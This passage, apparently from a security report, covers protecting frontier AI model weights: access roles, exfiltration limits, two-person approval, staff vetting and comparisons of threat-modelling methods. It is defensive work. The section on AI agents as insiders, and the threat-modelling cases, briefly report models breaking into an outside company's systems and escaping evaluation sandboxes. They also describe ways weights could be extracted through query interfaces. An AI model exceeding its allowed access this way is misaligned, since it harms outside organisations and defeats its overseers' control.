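- Reading the files means being able to open the weights in any program.
- Copying means being able to put the weights on another machine.
- Administering means controlling the machines that hold the weights, including their software and accounts.

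RAND warns that anyone who can read the weights directly can easily copy them. A developer that lets staff read the weights but forbids them to make copies is therefore relying on their honesty.

The table shows what some common roles might need. The entries are illustrative.

| Role | Use | Run approved code | Read files | Copy files | Administer machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
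| Serving engineer | Yes | Yes | No, because the loading program reads them | Through an approved release program | No |
| Evaluator | Yes | For some tests | No | No | No |
| Administrator | Not for this work | Maintenance programs only | No, but may be able to | No, but may be able to | Yes |
| Contractor | For some projects | Rarely | No | No | Only for repairs, with an escort |

Administrators' access is harder to restrict because control of a machine can give them abilities their work doesn't require. Confidential computing and the protections for administrator credentials described earlier can reduce this problem.

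Everyone else can use software in place of most direct access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would let authorized users reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and suggests two designs for that interface.

One design offers a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed. Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function repeatedly. If a function returns any single weight on request, a program could copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own formula for scoring the model's errors, because they could design one that reveals the weights.

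The other design lets researchers run any code but limits how much data they can take out. In RAND's example, each approved researcher can take out 1 GB a month, and at most 50 accounts have this allowance. If a thief compressed the trillion-parameter model to 500 GB, removing it would take about 42 years through one account and ten months through all 50. If the thief compressed it to 125 GB, all 50 accounts would need two and a half months. The allowance is therefore a strong defense against one dishonest researcher, but a much weaker one against an intruder who controls the account system.

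RAND also suggests capping total yearly output at less than 1% of the weights' size. For this 2 TB model, that cap would leave each of the 50 researchers only about 33 MB a month, so a developer can't simply adopt both of RAND's figures.

### Approval and expiry

Even a good interface needs rules about who can use it. Permissions tend to accumulate as people change projects, so each one should expire unless someone renews it. The developer should also remove a person's access, including any keys their programs use, on the day they leave or change roles.

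Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. Separation of duties is a broader rule that divides a task so that no one person controls all of it. For example, the engineer who writes a program that reads the weights should not also approve it, and neither the engineer nor the approver should be able to edit the log.

Two-person approval works much better when few people have authority. Suppose each authorized person has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having a compromised account, independently of the others:

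| Authorized people | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Among 200 people, there are probably two who could collude by approving each other's requests. The developer can make this harder by having the system choose the approver at random. A dishonest requester would then have about a 1% chance of drawing a compromised approver on each request. The system must also prevent people from canceling and resubmitting a request until they get the approver they want.

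For SL2, RAND recommends recording every sensitive interaction, including access to the weights and changes to code that can reach them, in a log that people can add to but not edit. Someone still has to read the log, since Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for months before anyone found them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that developers also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate sensitive information that was never in a file.

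### One request, from start to expiry

Suppose an engineer has to convert a model's weights to a format that new serving machines can use. This invented request requires both reading and copying:

1. On Monday morning, the engineer names the model version, the conversion program, the destination and the reason, and asks for four hours.
2. The access system confirms that the engineer's role allows such requests and that reviewers have signed the program.
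3. The model's owner confirms that the work is necessary. A security officer, chosen at random from those on duty, checks the destination and the time limit.
4. The system gives a four-hour credential to the program, not the engineer. The program can read one version of the weights and write one copy to the named store.
5. The program finishes in three hours. The system withdraws the credential and adds the new copy to the registry, with an owner and a date for review.
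6. The engineer receives a report of the conversion but never opens the weights.

If the program had needed a fifth hour, the engineer would have had to make another request.

If the converted model starts failing at 3 a.m. and customers lose service, the engineer on call may be unable to restore the previous version because the usual approver doesn't answer. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's advice to consider the risks of dual authorization when safety requires an immediate response. Letting any one of several people approve makes a delay less likely. If each of three approvers is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be unreachable only 0.1% of the time.

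For the remaining cases, the developer can approve a few actions in advance that one person may take alone. The engineer could load the previous version onto the existing serving machines for an hour while the system alerts the security team, and two people would review the action the next morning. The emergency permission should not cover copying weights to a new destination, because an intruder could cause an outage to exploit that permission.

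### Published rules

Anthropic announced two-party authorization for access to model weights when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The rule would protect against a company's own CEO only if the CEO couldn't order a subordinate to approve a request.

OpenAI's best-known policy restricts information about sensitive projects. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company limited it to small groups, a practice known internally as "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that colleagues belonged to the project's group before discussing it in shared offices. Tenting resembles RAND's research compartments, but it doesn't show who could read the weights.

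The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access weights. Some insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless a developer cut the number drastically, for example to the "low tens". Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can ease the conflict. That seems right, because a developer could let hundreds of researchers run approved code while letting only a handful of people authorize a copy of the weights.

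The EU's code of practice calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably obtain that access. The checks also cover people with access to the systems that control permissions. The code also calls on developers to review who has access at least every six months and to train staff to recognize insider threats.

The "low tens" is the view of some of the experts, and the 50 accounts are RAND's example, so neither number describes a real company. No leading developer appears to have published how many people can read or copy its weights. A developer could disclose this number without naming anyone, and outsiders could then see whether it was growing.

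### The SL5 draft's five staff levels

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail.

| Level | Obligations | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
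| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also report travel and follow two-person approval | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references |
| SenL-5 | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work in restricted systems |

The developer would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. At least one SenL-5 custodian would have to take part in approving any operation on the weights.

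The physical rules could expand SenL-5 staff well beyond a small group of custodians. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and every machine on the SL5 network has to be in one. A researcher who uses that network but never handles the weights would therefore need either SenL-5 status or a constant escort. If 300 such researchers worked on site under escort and one escort could watch ten of them, the developer would need 30 escorts on each shift. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times.

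Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states, because a company can't search government records as an official investigator can. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a working copy of a later revision, gives developers a choice between using the five levels and entering a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff. The partnership would give stronger assurance but might require new legislation.

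### AI agents as holders of access

Insiders now include AI agents as well as employees. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it was running about 30,000 AI agents at a time. An agent that edits training code or starts experiments may have as much access as the person who assigned the work.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, applies the US government's definition of insider risk to AI models. That definition covers harm done through authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agent that deletes a checkpoint because it misunderstood an instruction is an insider risk even without bad intentions. Apollo Research also notes that authorized access can include special knowledge of an organization. An agent that has read the whole codebase may know where the weak points are even if it has no permission to open the weights.

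Developers describe some limits on their agents. Anthropic, for example, says it cut the number of programs with standing access to systems that contain weights, and OpenAI says it restricts Astra's networks and tools. Neither company appears to have published how many agents can reach systems that contain weights, or a full list of what those agents may do.

Each agent should have its own identity, a named human owner, and permissions that expire when its task ends. If it uses a researcher's account, no one can tell from the log which of them acted, and the agent gets permissions it doesn't need. An agent that starts other agents shouldn't be able to give them more access than it has.

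Two-person approval is not an independent check when one agent approves another's request and both run the same model, because they may share a flaw or the same hostile text may mislead both. But people can't review every request. If 30,000 agents each made one request a day and each review took two minutes, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, or the full working day of 125 people. It makes more sense for people to approve types of routine task in advance and individually review any request to read, copy or change weights.

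### Slower work and closer monitoring

Access rules take up staff time. If 40 researchers each make two requests a week and two approvers each spend ten minutes on every request, the reviews take about 27 hours a week. Waiting may be the bigger problem, since an approver who is in meetings all afternoon can delay an experiment until the next day. In RAND's study, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The best response is to make the safe route quick, because a researcher who can start an approved program at once has little reason to ask for the weight files.

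Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for research insights than for weights. Protecting insights requires restrictions on conversations, documents and travel, while most rules about weights affect only the systems that hold them.

Monitoring can also become intrusive. NIST's guidance on insider threats notes that conflicts with colleagues and ongoing disgruntlement sometimes precede insider crimes, which is a reason to look beyond computer logs. But it also warns that using personnel records raises serious privacy concerns, and it advises involving lawyers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they describe would be feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Recording every action on a machine that holds weights is much easier for a developer to justify than watching an employee's private life. The records also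 need protection, as Meta's exposed database of employee activity showed.

### Vetting by nationality

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

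A nationality rule could exclude many of the people who build these models. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes US citizens, so it overstates how many researchers such a rule would affect, but many would still be affected.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for vetting people according to their access and conduct. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a screening against government restriction lists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related evaluations would face questions about regular travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would undergo the strictest checks.

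This is fairer than a ban and more secure, because citizens can sell secrets too. Nationality still matters in some cases, since export rules can require a license for a particular employee, and the United States has a policy of denying Chinese nationals access to some military technical data. Just Security suggests keeping affected employees out of certain weapons evaluations instead of cutting them off from models generally.

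California law lets job applicants request a copy of some background reports, which could reveal to an applicant that they are under a counterintelligence inquiry. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation. But an applicant who never sees the evidence can't correct a mistake, so someone independent should be able to review a refusal.

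### Whistleblowers and outside testers

Limits on access to the weights rarely stop employees from reporting danger, because employees can show that a company ignored a warning without having the weights. Compartments and monitoring are more of an obstacle, since an employee may see only part of the evidence or fear that managers will notice a message to a regulator. The SL5 draft's restrictions on former custodians could discourage them from reporting even after they leave.

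California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may have to rely on general whistleblower laws. Developers could extend the same protection to all staff and keep managers from searching the monitoring records to find out who made a report.

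Outside testers face a similar difficulty, since some tests require access to more than a model's answers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends independent auditing and structured access, which gives people controlled use of a model without handing it over. It also suggests that developers can leave security-sensitive details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see those details.

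An evaluator who wants to examine a model's internal activations could submit a program to run through the approved interface, but the developer would then see the test in advance and could reject it or prepare the model for it. An independent reviewer could instead check the program for ways to leak weights and keep the test confidential until it has run. If the developer still refused, it should have to give its reasons in writing, and the evaluator should be free to publish the refusal.

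## Starting from assets, attackers or the system: a comparison

A developer can derive protection tiers, network zones and access rules from a list of assets. But Adam Shostack, who was responsible for threat modeling in Microsoft's secure development program, thinks most teams should start with something other than assets.

### Shostack's objection and Peterson's reply

In his 2014 book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, Shostack noted that people use "asset" to mean things attackers want, things the owner wants to protect, and stepping stones to either. Unreleased weights are an asset in the first two senses, while a time server is only a stepping stone. A team can spend a meeting deciding whether the time server belongs on the asset list without learning how someone might attack it.

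Shostack's main objection to starting from assets is that a list of them doesn't lead to threats. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, he argues that the team still needs another method to find out what could go wrong. He accepts that assets help to rank threats, but a team can do this after finding the threats.

Gunnar Peterson, a security consultant who reviewed the book, had no objection to starting from the software at a software company. At a bank, a healthcare company or a supply chain business, he found it easier to win support by starting with accounts, confidential data and suppliers' access. More staff can take part in that discussion, and threats are easier to connect to the harm they would do to the business.

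Shostack answered with the example of a retail bank. An asset-centric model would naturally start with the general ledger, the bank's central record and the only place where money moves between accounts. Apart from office computers, nearly every system can reach the ledger, including the website, the card systems and the tax calculators. Even a tax calculator that seems to need only read access can often move money, because it handles deductions and withholding. Listing every system with access to the money therefore produces a model of the bank's software. It also takes more work, because the team needs people who can explain the business processes.

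He conceded that a consultant working for senior managers may have to follow the money, because the managers don't know how their systems connect. But he recommended that people who build or run the software start with what they know best. He still preferred that approach in a 2020 interview with SE Radio, a software engineering podcast.

His answer is convincing for a team at an AI developer that is changing one system, such as the software that sends weights to rollout workers, but less so for the company as a whole. The bank's money is in one ledger that running software uses every day, but a model of an AI developer's software would miss a checkpoint on a retired disk that no program reads, or a training trick that exists only in a researcher's memory. The company also has to decide whether to spend its next million dollars protecting weights, research or training data, and no single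 team's diagram covers all three.

### The case for starting from attackers

Deciding how much protection is enough requires some idea of who might attack. A locked server room may stop an amateur but not a state. Thinking about attackers can also reveal assets the owner has overlooked, such as a model's answers, which a competitor could collect for distillation.

Shostack thinks starting from attackers works very well against a foreign army, which has a known doctrine, physical limits and weapons that take years to develop. It works less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. He also doubts that people can be trained to think like an attacker in a repeatable way, and suggests that teams who use this approach work from a small standard set of attackers.

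A developer that misjudges its attackers may build the wrong defenses. A list of attackers limited to spies, criminals and dishonest employees would not have included OpenAI's own models, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer may also list the right attacker but underestimate their skill or patience.

Persona non Grata, a method in which analysts invent attackers with particular motives and skills, has a similar weakness. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, it tends to find only some types of threat, though it produces few false alarms and consistent results.

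### Five cases in hindsight

The next table applies each starting point to five cases. The entries are judgments made in hindsight, and another analyst could reasonably disagree with some of them. They assume a competent analyst who used only one starting point and didn't know what would happen.

| Case | Starting from assets | Starting from attackers | Starting from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
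| Mistral leak | **Found:** the copy held by an early-access customer. **Missed:** who might leak it | **Found:** spies and competitors. **Missed:** a customer's employee with legitimate access | **Found:** weights leaving the company. **Missed:** what people did with them afterwards |
| Ding case | **Found:** who could open the chip and software designs. **Missed:** text copied into a notes application | **Found:** an employee who might start a competing company. **Missed:** which files he would take | **Found:** a connection from work laptops to personal accounts. **Missed:** the copied notes, since copying text is normal |
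| Storm-0558 key theft | **Found:** a key two years past its planned retirement. **Missed:** that it also opened business email | **Found:** a state that wanted officials' email. **Missed:** the old key and the flaw in checking tokens | **Found:** the danger of forged tokens. **Missed:** the key's age |
| Mercor breach | **Found:** the data and messages Mercor held. **Missed:** the LiteLLM library, which few people would call valuable | **Found:** an extortion gang. **Missed:** the route through free software | **Found:** outside code with access to credentials, if the diagram included libraries. **Missed:** how sensitive the data was |
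| Alleged distillation campaigns | **Found:** answers in bulk, if the analyst counted outputs as assets. **Missed:** the proxy services | **Found:** competitors who wanted the model's skills. **Missed:** how ordinary each account would look | **Found:** fraudulent accounts. **Missed:** the harm, since customers are supposed to receive answers |

No single starting point works best in all five cases. An asset list is most useful for the Mistral leak, because it leads the developer to ask whether the customer needed its own copy. Thinking about attackers helps most with Ding and with distillation, where people misused access that looked legitimate. Starting from the system is most likely to reveal the weakness in Mercor's software. In the Storm-0558 case, an asset list and a system diagram would each have revealed part of the problem, and fixing either part would have kept the group out of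 organizations' email.

A threat model would have helped Microsoft and Google only if it had led someone to act. Microsoft had already planned to retire its key, and Google already had records of Ding's uploads.

The five cases are also a biased sample, because somebody noticed each of them. If a state has copied a developer's weights without anyone noticing, that theft might be a reason to choose a different starting point.

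### How established methods combine the three

RAND's 2024 study started from one asset, model weights, then graded five classes of attacker and listed 38 routes they could take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker classes to insights. The developer has to choose an insight and a class of attacker, and the framework is designed to show what security the whole organization would probably need to protect that insight from that class.

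Routes matter more in the 2026 study because an insight can leak in many ways. Its central measure, compartments, limits what a thief can get by any route. According to the study, a developer that wants to protect its insights must first protect the weights of the underlying models to a suitable level, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

Several methods in Shevchenko and colleagues' survey also mix the starting points:

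- In OCTAVE, analysts describe the threats to each critical asset, look for weaknesses in the systems and then plan improvements. The method takes a lot of time, and its documentation is long and vague.
- In PASTA, they set business objectives, diagram the system, model attacks on it and estimate the harm to the business.
- In Trike, they record which people may do what to each asset, then draw a data-flow diagram and look for threats. Each threat becomes the top of an attack tree, a diagram that branches into the ways an attacker could reach a goal.

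The survey describes these methods without testing whether one order of steps works better than another.

### Experiments with students

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published the first measurements of STRIDE in 2015, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They observed 57 master's students working in teams to analyze a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task, about half of it writing up the results. These teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting the writing.

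About 81% of the threats the student teams reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of those that applied. One team missed 2 threats and another missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more, and the students did not seem to realize how much they had missed.

The researchers arrived at the 36% figure by comparing each report with a catalog of threats from the STRIDE handbook, so a team got no credit for a threat outside that catalog. An AI researcher revealing a training trick over dinner, for example, would probably not have counted. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have done better.

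An observation of four teams in the third year is more relevant to asset lists. Before using STRIDE, the teams wrote rules for who could access what in the system. They concentrated on information such as news stories and paid much less attention to services. All four assumed users would somehow prove who they were, but overlooked how the system would manage passwords and other credentials. After using STRIDE, they covered services and credentials much better, although some of their rules became too technical.

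This fits the concern that people asked to list what is valuable will forget meta-assets. But it is weak evidence, because the teams had gained more practice by the time they used STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary.

Scandariato and colleagues report that Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in an experiment with 63 students. Attack trees begin with an attacker's goal, while misuse cases begin with what the system does. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct.

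In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), Tuma and Scandariato had master's students use one of two versions of STRIDE, examining either each part of the system separately or pairs of parts that interact. They found no significant difference in speed or accuracy between the versions. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). The teams that examined pairs did somewhat better, but the difference was again not significant, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024). Both versions start from the system, so neither experiment helps a developer choose between starting points.

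### The closest test of an early asset analysis

*Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment. It compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version that adds an asset analysis before the search for threats. Both methods use a data-flow diagram.

With eSTRIDE, analysts rate how much each asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter and write the ratings on the diagram. They trace the highly rated assets from source to destination and skip types of threat that affect only low-rated properties. For a truck's software update, for example, integrity mattered far more than secrecy, so the analysts could skip threats that would only reveal the software and concentrate on those that would alter it.

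The study had 15 participants from two automotive companies, a truck maker and a self-driving company. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE to analyze the same system. The truck maker's teams had security experience, while the self-driving company's teams were mostly novices.

| Result | Truck maker: STRIDE | Truck maker: eSTRIDE | Self-driving company: STRIDE | Self-driving company: eSTRIDE |
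|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium or low priority | 8 | 5 | 34 | 17 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, but they did not find them any sooner, and they found fewer other threats. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member and worked about a third longer. It still found about 50% more high-priority threats per hour, which is a useful gain.

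The difference warrants caution because each company had only one pair of teams, so it could come from how well particular people worked together. Also, some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and the research team decided which threats were correct and how important they were, although it discussed unclear cases with the companies.

An early asset analysis can also cause developers to overlook a real danger. For example, the evaluation sandboxes that let Anthropic's models reach external organizations held nothing sensitive. Tuma and colleagues did not test the assumption that serious threats are always connected to highly rated assets, but they saw nothing in the two companies that contradicted it.

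None of these experiments compares a pure asset-first method with an attacker-first or system-first one, and no such comparison appears to have been published. Tuma and colleagues describe a case study in which 25 practitioners used Center of Gravity, a method adapted from military strategy that considers risk first. The practitioners' results were very accurate, and they still considered threat modeling useful 120 days later, but they tried only one method.

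### An order of work

The evidence gives modest support to starting with a short asset list and moving quickly to the system:

1. List the main assets and rate the harm from theft, alteration and loss. Have experienced people check the ratings. In Tuma and colleagues' study, the novice STRIDE team's priorities for threats matched the researchers' only 32% of the time, compared with 73% for the experienced team.
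2. Draw the systems that hold or control the highest-rated assets, and follow each asset to every place it goes. Start at the trust boundaries, where both companies' teams found many of the serious threats.
3. Choose the attackers that each asset should withstand. Consider what else they might want, and add anything missing to the list.
4. Check the remaining parts of the system with a list such as STRIDE, including those that hold nothing valuable. This gives the team a chance to catch forgotten credentials and ratings that were too low.

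The asset list doesn't have to be complete before the second step, because later steps will add to it. A team working on one program can follow Shostack's advice and begin with its own diagram, then use the company's existing ratings to decide which threats to fix first.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the first two, it comes mainly from four teams at two automotive companies, and for the fourth, mainly from student teams. For the third, it comes from the cases and RAND's practice, since no experiment has measured what grading attackers adds.

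The experiments also lasted hours or days and covered one system each, while a frontier developer has to list assets across a whole company and keep the list current. None tested how well a method finds ways to steal what people know, or followed an organization long enough to learn whether finding more threats led to fewer thefts.
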